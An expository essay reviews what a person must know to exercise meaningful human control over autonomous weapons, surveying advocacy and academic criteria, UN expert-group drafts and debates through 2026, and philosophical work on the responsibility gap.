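# What a person must know to control an autonomous system: the epistemic conditions for meaningful human control

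## Why control was said to require knowledge, and the first lists of criteria

Meaningful human control is a standard for the use of autonomous systems, especially autonomous weapons. It requires people to have substantive control, which is more than pressing a button when the machine prompts them. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate about weapons in 2013, and governments, lawyers, engineers and philosophers have argued ever since about what such control requires. Most of their answers involve knowledge. Someone who does not understand the machine, or who knows nothing about what is happening where it operates, does not control it, even if they can reach the controls. An epistemic condition is a requirement about what a person must know, perceive or be able to judge to count as in control.

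An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2014) noted that no definition had international agreement, but *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) reports that the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and the groups that want a ban all use some version of the definition above. Britain's Ministry of Defence was an exception, because it reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand higher-level intent.

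Such a weapon carries a description of its targets, for instance the radar return of an incoming missile, and fires when its sensors find a match. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Guns that defend warships against missiles have worked this way for decades. That gap in knowledge may not matter much at sea, with little in the sky except the missile, but it could matter a great deal in a town.

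Writers often sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon finds targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. These terms don't specify what the person knows. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* points out that "in the loop" could cover someone who merely presses a button to begin an attack, or someone who programs the weapon for its mission.

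The diplomacy has taken place mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 that prohibits or restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty rests on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect, and to take precautions. States first met under the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. They later assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus and uses its own wording.

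### Where the phrase came from

On 23 April 2013 a small British organisation, Article 36, hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. The same day, Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced the group's paper on British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), which cites two official statements. A minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords a month earlier that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal provided the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

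The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a government could let the machine choose whom to attack and still truthfully say that a human was involved. Article 36 replied that setting parameters is clearly not enough, and the word "meaningful" distinguishes sufficient human control from this minimal involvement.

Article 36 then set three requirements for each individual attack. First, the operator and others who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. The group warned that control stops being meaningful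 when one system carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration.

Weapons already in service help explain why information comes first on the list. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns and shells that sense their own targets were automatic long before 2013. Article 36 observed that people defended these weapons as legal because the operator both understands how the sensors work and controls where and for how long they run. The ministry offered no guidance on how to set those limits on place and duration so that together they would secure control of the attack, and much of the later literature tries to supply it.

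The group was probably not the first to use the phrase. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit it with the first use, but Amoroso and Tamburrini found the phrase in an article on robotic warfare that Adams published around 2001. The campaigners turned it into a proposed rule of international law. Barely a year later, control over targeting and attack decisions emerged as the main common ground at the first CCW meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*.

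Some of that agreement rested on vagueness. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that one speaker meant control over a weapon system, another control over its critical functions, and a third control over each strike. Horowitz and Scharre worried about "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". The vagueness also affected the proposed ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. If a treaty used that description, nobody could tell which weapons it banned until someone defined such control.

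### Two premises, and what makes a condition epistemic

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for CCW diplomats, states the reasoning most plainly. It begins with two premises: that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who simply presses a "fire" button in response to indications from a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense. Moyes was a managing partner of Article 36, which had already made much the same point about pressing a button to British parliamentarians (Article 36, 2015).

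The first premise is more a report of an opinion than an argument for it. Somebody who thinks a machine might one day fight more lawfully than soldiers can reject it outright, and Roff and Moyes offer nothing there to change that person's mind. The second is harder to reject because it is a claim about what control is, and it holds whether or not one favours a ban. It also makes knowledge relevant, because if pressing a button is not enough for control, then control must also depend on the state of mind of the person pressing it.

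Horowitz and Scharre describe a case they trace to the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room with instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon every time, yet nobody would say that this person has any serious control over it.

Giving the person who fires the weapon when a bulb lights up a second button to stop it would meet a condition of power, but it would not help much, because the person would have no idea when to press it. Making the person legally answerable for every death would meet a condition of accountability, but on its own it would only settle who is punished. If the person learned what makes the bulb light up, how often it lights by mistake, what is at the target and what the weapon will do there, this would begin to look like control. Knowledge alone is not enough, however. An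 analyst who sees and understands everything on a screen but has no means of stopping the strike does not control it.

In practice the three sorts of condition depend on each other. Roff and Moyes appeal to Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which puts the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander cannot weigh civilian harm that she has no means of foreseeing. Accountability in court also presupposes knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a war crime requires a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a commander who could not have known what the weapon would do may escape conviction even if her conduct was otherwise criminal.

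Some conditions are only indirectly epistemic. Predictability and transparency are properties of the machine, and the time available depends on the circumstances. They matter for control because the person needs them to gain knowledge and make judgments.

How much a person must know depends partly on a legal dispute that Horowitz and Scharre describe but do not settle. On one view, meaningful human control is only a way to ensure that people obey the existing law of war, so a commander needs only the information required to comply. On the other view, it is a separate requirement, and a weapon that complied fully with the existing law of war would still be illegal if people did not control it. The second view allows for stricter epistemic conditions, but its proponents need to explain what the extra knowledge is for.

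### The lists

The strictest early list came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers and campaigners unrelated to the Red Cross. ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), which Denise Garcia read out at the CCW on 14 May, gives three minimum conditions. The weapon's commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area and the wider situation there, and able to notice and respond to any changes since the planning stage. The attack must involve active cognitive participation, with enough time to deliberate on the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on likely and possible accidental effects. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack rapidly.

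ICRAC asked for full awareness, whereas Article 36's 2013 paper had asked for adequate information. ICRAC also required the person to use the information. Its phrase "active cognitive participation" rules out someone who has a complete file but approves the strike without opening it, though this would be hard for an inspector to check. In 2018 ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* split the conditions into five and stated that full awareness must exist when a specific attack begins.

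Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started instead from how soldiers, pilots and sailors use weapons now and asked what those uses have in common. They identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers, testers and trainers have done their work well enough for operators to have effective control. The second component measures sufficient knowledge by lawfulness, a standard that lawyers can debate. The third is also new, because it treats preparation long before the battle as part of control.

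Roff and Moyes treat a technology as a tool for turning a person's intent into an outcome in some context, so the user has to understand the outcome, the tool and the context. They ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, for accurate information, for timely action with a potential for timely intervention, and for accountability to a certain standard. By transparency they mean that someone can interrogate the system about the decisions, goals, subgoals or reasoning behind what it did, which requires much more than knowing how it usually behaves. They are less strict than ICRAC about intervention, since "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene instead of a human. This concession is larger than it looks, because a safety circuit that trips in a picosecond preserves someone's intent without anyone being aware of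 what is happening at the time.

They insist, however, that the knowledge that counts is the tactical commander's. Control has to exist over each attack, and a general's approval of the campaign does not provide it. Otherwise, they argue, the word "attack" will come to cover whatever a wide-ranging weapon does in a week, and the commander will have less and less information, until she can predict almost nothing.

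In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018) of the University of Sheffield offered a five-level scale instead of a list, adapting research on how people supervise automated machinery. At the first level, a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack. At the second, a program offers a list of targets and a human chooses. At the third, the program selects a target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, in the wording ICIP prints, the program selects and the human has restricted time to veto. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement. The first three levels all put a human in the loop, so the scale distinguishes situations that the phrase "in the loop" groups together. Sharkey connects the scale to people's habit of treating what they see as all there is. Someone who glances at a man firing a rifle may take him for an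 enemy when he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. If a program has already picked out the man as a target, the person has even less reason to look closely.

Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed a rule based on the scale. The first two levels should be the default everywhere. The third, approval of the program's choice, would be enough for targets that humans have already mapped at the planning stage. The fourth, a veto, would be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome. The fifth would never be acceptable. They think any single formula for all weapons is too permissive or too restrictive, and this seems right. But they also reworded the fourth level to describe a supervisor who "retains the power to override", and so dropped the mention of restricted time, which was the important part for the question of knowledge.

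Boulanin and colleagues shifted attention from the user's mind to the conditions in which the weapon is used. They proposed controls on the weapon's parameters (type of target, area, duration, effects, fail-safes), controls on the environment (using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out), and controls through human supervision and intervention. They required the user to have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the attack. A commander can reach that certainty by learning more about the weapon or by limiting what could go wrong.

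Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, compared official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and found five common elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering is the military term for choosing the means to produce a desired effect on a target, and for Kwik it includes the decision not to use the weapon at all, which is the strongest control anyone has. Context control means limiting what the weapon may do, where and for how long.

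Awareness comes first in his scheme because the rest depends on it. It means understanding the system, the environment, and how the system will react to that environment, including to an enemy who tries to fool it. The commander uses this awareness to choose a weapon and set limits, and awareness and limits together allow prediction. A commander who understands a weapon poorly can compensate, up to a point, by limiting it more tightly. Accountability comes last, since someone who had this knowledge and still deployed the weapon recklessly cannot plead ignorance.

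Kwik's method obscures disagreement over how much awareness control requires. He gave every statement equal weight and searched for common ground, so a demand for adequate information and a demand for full awareness both count as support for "awareness". He could not find common ground on a live link between weapon and operator, which some of his sources insist on and others actively reject, but he keeps it in the framework with a warning.

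### Would a bomber pilot pass?

Horowitz and Scharre proposed testing all such lists against weapons in uncontroversial use today. They argued that a definition that rules out these weapons will not be adopted and fails to capture what is new about autonomy. One example is a pilot who drops an ordinary unguided bomb on a fixed target that commanders, lawyers and staff officers have chosen and approved. The pilot finds the target with sensors and computers, then releases the bomb. The table shows what each list contains and whether this pilot would meet it.

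| List | What people must know or judge | What people must be able to do | Preparation and accountability | Distinctive demand | The pilot with the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Adequate information on target area, mission aims and effects | Start each attack by a positive action | Planners and operators answer for the outcome | The reason why a specific object came up as a target | Passes, if the planners' knowledge counts |
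| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area; active thought, with time for it | React to any change; suspend or abort rapidly | No separate item | Completeness of awareness; time to deliberate | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough about target, weapon and context to ensure lawfulness | Decide consciously; no recall after launch | Design, testing and training; accountability follows | Training and testing as part of control | Passes |
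| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Outcome sought, technology and context | Act in time; some potential for intervention | Predictable, reliable, transparent technology; accountability to a standard | A system that people can question about its reasoning | Passes until release, doubtful afterwards |
| Sharkey, 2018 | Deliberation about the target at the first level | From free choice down to a brief veto, then nothing | No separate item | Degrees of control in place of a threshold | First level, through the planners |
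| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | Reasonable certainty about effects | Limit the effects; supervise and intervene where necessary | Limits on target, area and time; fail-safes | Control of the environment itself | Passes |
| Kwik, 2022 | System, environment and their interaction; prediction | Choose or reject the weapon; set limits | Accountability as the end product | A fixed order, with awareness first | Passes, unless a live link is compulsory |

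The objection is strong against ICRAC. The pilot does not have full awareness of the target area, and nobody in war ever has. Horowitz and Scharre remark that people have used weapons without a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and nobody could call back a rock once it was thrown. Read literally, the 2014 list would prohibit even a sling. The 2018 revision helps a little by requiring full awareness only at the start of an attack, but it keeps the word "full" and the duty to react to any change.

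The objection is weaker against the demand for a means to abort. A bomb released at five kilometres falls for roughly half a minute towards a target that a person has chosen, so being unable to recall it matters little. It matters far more for an autonomous weapon, which may circle for hours and select its target after launch, and ICRAC's members could fairly answer that they were writing rules for autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre have shown that a means to abort cannot be a requirement of control in general, but it might still be the right requirement for weapons that keep selecting targets after launch.

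Existing military practice easily meets their own criteria, because they drew the criteria from it. A standard made in this way is hard to use to condemn anything that armies already do. They say, for example, that a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an enemy beyond visual range has meaningful control, although machines provide all the information and the decision may take seconds. They distinguish this pilot from the person with the light bulb because the pilot combines the sensor readings with other knowledge, about the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, and makes a judgment. This is a good answer, and it makes control depend on what the pilot knows. It also implies that a pilot who fires whenever the display shows a hostile symbol has no more control than the person with the bulb.

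The bomber pilot satisfies several of the lists only because other people know things that he does not. Horowitz and Scharre accept that no single operator needs the complete picture, and that each may rely on what others have decided, as long as reliance does not become blind trust. Somebody in the chain knows why that building is a target. When a machine selects the target instead, there may be part of the picture that nobody knows. The description in Boulanin and colleagues captures this change better than any demand for total awareness does. The bomber pilot lacks a full view of the area but knows the target, the time and the place, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know any of these.

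### Five ways to outstrip an overseer

Several of these authors had in mind machines that are fast and tireless but have poor judgment. ICRAC granted that computers respond faster than people and handle dull routines better, but reserved deliberation for humans. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that learning systems can make catastrophic errors that a human operator "would easily detect and avoid". An overseer with enough time and information will usually catch the mistakes of such machines. But a system can also exceed its overseer in speed, volume of decisions, opacity, competence or capacity to change, and a remedy for one of these may not help with another.

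In the familiar case, a missile approaches a ship too fast for a sailor to assess it and respond. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automatic defences against such attacks. A person decides when to activate the system, watches it, and can turn it off, but does not approve each shot.

A high volume of decisions can leave too little time for checking, even when no single decision has to be fast. Imagine a program that proposes one target a minute to an officer who needs ten minutes to check a target properly. Over a twelve-hour shift, the program makes 720 proposals and the officer has time to check 72. Fewer proposals would help her, and more officers might, but slowing down any one decision would not.

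An overseer may have plenty of time to watch an opaque system and still not understand why it acts as it does. Kwik repeats a famous story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from those of enemy tanks with high accuracy. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy figure would have trusted the network, but it was sorting the photographs by whether the sky was overcast or sunny.

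Competence is a further condition, and none of the lists includes it. A club chess player supervising a program far stronger than any human, for example, knows the rules, sees the whole board, and may have an hour for each move. When the program gives up its queen, the player still cannot tell whether the move is a blunder or a winning sacrifice. More information about the position would not help, because the player lacks the ability to judge that information.

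An operator's knowledge of a system can become outdated if the system keeps learning in the field. Kwik counts such learning among the settings a commander may want to switch off, since it can improve performance while making the system less predictable. An operator who trained for a month on such a weapon knows how it behaved during that month. After some weeks of learning at the front, it may respond differently to the same truck on the same road, and she can't find that out from her training or the original test results.

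## What governments agreed in the UN expert group

Unlike campaigners and scholars, diplomats in the CCW's expert group had to find wording that every participating government would accept, because a single objection can keep a phrase out of a consensus text. Between 2019 and 2026 they moved from a general principle about people and machines to a detailed set of elements, some of which concern what a person must anticipate, understand or be able to stop.

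### From interaction to judgement and control

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which SIPRI later reprinted. Under one of them, human-machine interaction may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. Its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. An engineer who tunes the targeting software and a sailor who switches the weapon on both interact with the machine. A government could therefore follow this principle without any one person knowing much about a given attack.

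In 2023 the treaty's member states told the group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, put forward a draft, known as the rolling text, that delegates revised from session to session. Its central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He wrote a background paper on the phrase in 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

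Belgium's delegate recalled in 2026 that many delegations, including Belgium's, had first asked for meaningful human control and had accepted "judgement and control" as a compromise. "Meaningful" at least distinguished control from pressing a button, which "context-appropriate" does not do by itself because it leaves open who decides what is appropriate in a given context. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still arguing over what "context-appropriate" meant in September 2025, though 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the text.

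### The December 2025 text, clause by clause

The 18 December 2025 version of the UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025; the abbreviation is the UN's name for the group) shows what governments were prepared to write down before the last round of bargaining. The agreement was provisional because, according to a note at the top, nothing has reached consensus until everything has.

The strongest clause about knowledge, in Part III, prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This makes foresight a precondition of use, but how much foresight is required depends on existing law, which states interpret differently.

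The more detailed provisions come later. The advocates mostly demand that the person understand the system, be aware of the situation, have time to deliberate and be able to intervene. The table shows which of these demands each clause includes.

| Clause | Content | Condition it carries |
|---|---|---|
| III.6 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control, to keep use and effects lawful | All of them in general, none in particular |
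| III.7.A | A responsible chain of command; a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Judgement, and so some awareness of the situation |
| III.7.B | The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Understanding and awareness, in the form of foresight |
| III.7.C | No significant change to the mission parameters by the system without human intervention, including through real-time learning | Understanding that stays up to date |
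| III.7.D | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Ability to intervene, or a substitute for it |
| III.7.E | A defined perimeter and military targets only | None directly; it reduces the awareness a user needs |
| IV.4 | Testing, simulation, guidance and training, so that people understand capabilities, limitations and effects | Understanding of the system |
| IV.5 | Measures against unintended bias, including in data sets | None directly; it makes surprises less likely |
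| IV.6 | Measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking | Judgement |
| V.3 | Understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do | Understanding; the interface may also serve awareness |

Understanding the system gets the most attention, with training covered in both Part IV and Part V. But the practical measures are worded with "should", so a state that trained its operators badly would only be ignoring a recommendation, unless the poor training also led it to break existing law.

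The clauses cover awareness of the situation much less. None matches ICRAC's demand that the commander notice and respond to changes since the planning stage. Clause III.7.B is about foresight, and a commander can form her expectations before launch without looking at the target area again.

The deactivation clause is easy to satisfy without involving anybody, because it contains an "and/or". For example, a timer that destroys the weapon after six hours would limit the damage and may be a very good idea, but it does not depend on a person noticing that something has gone wrong.

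None of these clauses requires time to deliberate. The closest wording, "in a timely manner", describes how soon people can deactivate the weapon. One could argue that III.7.A implies time to deliberate, since assessing a legal obligation takes time. But in September 2026 the American delegate said that an assessment of the anticipated effects is always necessary, and that how much of one is feasible depends on how long people have. On this reading, having less time excuses a less thorough assessment. ICRAC would have concluded instead that a person without enough time to think does not have control.

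A limit on the number of engagements comes closest to protecting time in practice. If a weapon has to stop after three engagements and wait for fresh authorisation, its commander has a chance to review what it has done. The limit is also the only measure in the text that directly addresses how many decisions a machine makes. By September the chair had dropped it from his proposal. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked for it to be restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

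The clause on mission parameters covers cases where an operator's training is out of date because the weapon has kept learning. The September draft allowed substantial changes if a human carried them out or authorised them. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that lawful updates might happen within preset limits without a person. Belgium worried that someone at the manufacturer might approve a change the weapon proposed, and asked that the human be one who operates the system. Belgium had the better point about knowledge, because approval from someone who knows nothing about the operation adds no understanding of it.

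### Turning the phrase around

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" in the draft to "control and human judgement". Delegates spent much of 1 September on this change, as an automatic transcript of that afternoon shows (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

Israel supported the change. Its delegate argued that the older phrase, read as a single concept, led people to expect continuing human control over the weapon while it operates. On this view, people can also exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its parameters, planning the mission and deciding whether to activate it. Britain's delegate agreed with the new order and added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. In Britain's view, applying the law must remain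 a matter of human judgement.

The objection was that "human" now applies only to "judgement". Pakistan's delegate said that the word "control" on its own could suggest that a machine could control itself. That concern was plausible. Finland's delegate, who was making a different argument, said the same afternoon that every weapon reaches a point after which humans can no longer control it, but that an autonomous weapon's on-board intelligence could still abort the attack. A state could call that control, and in a sense it would be, but it would not require any person to know anything.

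To meet this worry, the chair had added a sentence saying that humans would exercise the control, directly or indirectly, provided that they determined, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use would comply with humanitarian law. Sri Lanka's delegate thought "indirectly" was a loophole. Norway and Pakistan were more troubled by the proviso, because it seemed to make a determination before activation sufficient. A commander who judged in good faith on Monday that a weapon would behave lawfully would meet the requirement even if she could do nothing about it on Tuesday. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Israel, by contrast, worried that the proviso required too much, since it might oblige a human to make a determination for each specific use.

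Ireland proposed that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation of the system. Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene usefully. The delegate argued that requiring this capacity would contradict the notion of autonomy. Norway replied that the wording meant only that if the law calls for a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. Norway said this did not require constant direct control.

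Norway's reading is coherent, but it does not resolve the missile case. Humanitarian law imposes a duty of constant care during an attack, and nobody can reassess anything in those few seconds. Singapore's example concerns weapons that act too fast for their operators within a single engagement, so it gives no reason to excuse a weapon that circles for hours. Ireland was worried about long gaps between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects. The American delegate accepted the worry and suggested a measure: to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the weapon and intervene, to the extent feasible. This would require more of the people operating the slow weapon than of those operating the fast one, who would have to do very little.

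There was wide agreement that people should judge by the anticipated effects. Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" because the law requires a forward-looking assessment, not perfect prediction. The Red Cross said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which need not mean directly controlling the weapon itself. Meeting this requirement then depends largely on what a person can foresee when she activates the weapon. The main disagreement, between Norway's camp and Israel's, was over whether she must also know what happens afterwards.

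### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The next day, delegates debated a draft paragraph which said that autonomous weapons should be predictable and reliable, and that people should be able to trace and explain what the weapons do. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 2 September, Mexico's delegate welcomed the terms as a basis for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru asked to keep predictability and reliability and to add traceability and explainability beside them, as keys to compliance with humanitarian law. Spain and Panama supported the paragraph as it stood.

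Australia's delegate accepted that the terms mattered to many states but said they had separate technical meanings. Australia asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", because a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful. Singapore supported this, noting that the United Arab Emirates and other delegations kept asking what standard of predictability the paragraph required. France had made the same proposal, and Japan backed it.

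The qualifier "adequately" may be the only way to make the requirement intelligible, though it does give a lenient government more leeway. Nothing is completely predictable, especially in a war, so a demand for predictability has to mean predictability to some degree, for some purpose. Australia at least named the purpose. If "adequately" means adequate for the judgement a person has to make, then a harder judgement requires a more predictable machine, and a weapon for use in a town would have to meet a higher standard than one for use at sea.

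Britain wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable" and had doubts about "traceable". Some delegations seemed to take "traceable" to mean that one could trace a weapon's conduct back to an accountable person. The British delegate explained that in technical usage it generally means that one can reconstruct a system's history, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Because this is close to explainability, she suggested using only "explainable" and specifying that the system be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Her suggestion has the merit of saying who needs the explanation, but an investigator can have a complete record of what a system did even when nobody can explain why it did it.

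Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which attended as observers, suggested a way around the dispute. They argued in a joint statement that other paragraphs already contained most of the substance. For example, the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects covered predictability, and the testing provisions covered much of reliability. Only traceability was not properly covered, and they proposed adding a sentence to ask states to keep records such as operational logs, so that people could later review how the weapon had functioned.

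### From "understood" to "can be understood"

Robert in den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September and explained the changes in that session, according to the United Nations transcript. He had kept some of the disputed terminology but clarified what the concepts meant and required in this context. He had also made what he called a small amendment. Earlier drafts asked states to ensure that people understood the systems and their effects. The new draft asked states to ensure that these *can* be understood, because he said an understanding is difficult to ensure.

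He is right that a government can't directly observe what an officer understands. Even with a manual, a course and an examination, the officer may still misunderstand the system. But armed forces face the same difficulty with pilots, and they address it by testing the pilot, not by certifying that the aircraft can be flown. A clause about understanding could similarly have required states to check what operators know.

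The new wording places the condition on the system instead of the person. Under the old wording, a state failed in its duty if a commander had never opened the manual. Now the state may have done enough if it provides a manual that a competent reader could follow. The clause also does not specify who must be able to understand the system. If a laboratory's specialists could work out a weapon's behaviour in a month, it is unclear whether the weapon "can be understood" by a captain who has only an afternoon.

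The weaker wording is still useful because a system so opaque that nobody can foresee its effects in use would not meet it, and further training would not solve that problem. The wording is less effective at dealing with ignorance.

States also disagreed that week about testing, which the December text had made one of the main routes to understanding. That text called for "realistic simulations" of operational use, but the word "realistic" had since been removed. Mexico and Australia asked to restore it, and Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of actual combat. Britain questioned whether simulations were necessary in every case, if states could establish a weapon's expected performance by other means.

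### What the group adopted, and how states read it

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128 and reported that the agreed text was not yet public. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, now lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The text could not be accessed for this account, which relies instead on the chair's summary and what delegates said around the adoption. The drafts quoted above are not the final wording.

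In den Bosch presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week. According to his summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report includes a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also includes a broad range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances can be understood. So the chair's amendment survived. His summary mentions none of the four disputed adjectives, but they may still be in the text. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

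Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood its working description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to strike. A weapon used against a class remains within the description, which seems to imply that a weapon sent against an identified formation may fall outside it. If so, part of the definition now depends on whether a person knows what the weapon is going to hit.

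Türkiye's delegate then read out the terms on which the country would join the consensus. Under those terms, the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that the report did not require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state that buys a weapon without access to the code or the data has to rely on its own tests and on whatever the seller chooses to disclose, which limits what its officers can know about the weapon.

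The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mention control. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. In Geneva the American delegate said that the law requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians in every attack. He did not include the ability to intervene because he regarded it as sometimes infeasible. He also objected to "timely" deactivation, arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on a weapon's operation.

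Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If states can choose the form of control, agreeing to the principle commits them to very little. A government could accept the principle and still use a supervisor who approves whatever appears on the screen, and other governments would have no agreed test by which to object.

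### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Most governments also wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a Swiss broadcaster's account in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

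The meeting closed in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group. The group is to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It still wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and it pointed to a resolution from the previous month in which 163 states called for negotiations. A majority of that size is not enough in the expert group, where a recommendation for a binding protocol will need the consent of the United States and Russia.

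## What ethicists require: a system that follows human reasons and a person who understands it

Governments have not agreed on a test for meaningful human control, but philosophers have proposed one. They began by asking who is responsible when a machine does harm, and drew on the old idea that people are responsible only for what they could have known. Aristotle held that an act done through ignorance of the particular circumstances is not voluntary. A cook who serves a poisonous mushroom is not to blame if it had passed every test.

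*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines leave nobody who meets this condition. Its premise is that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives on the basis of those facts. The operator of an ordinary machine can do this because the operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal use. She can therefore predict its behavior, and control passes to her from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

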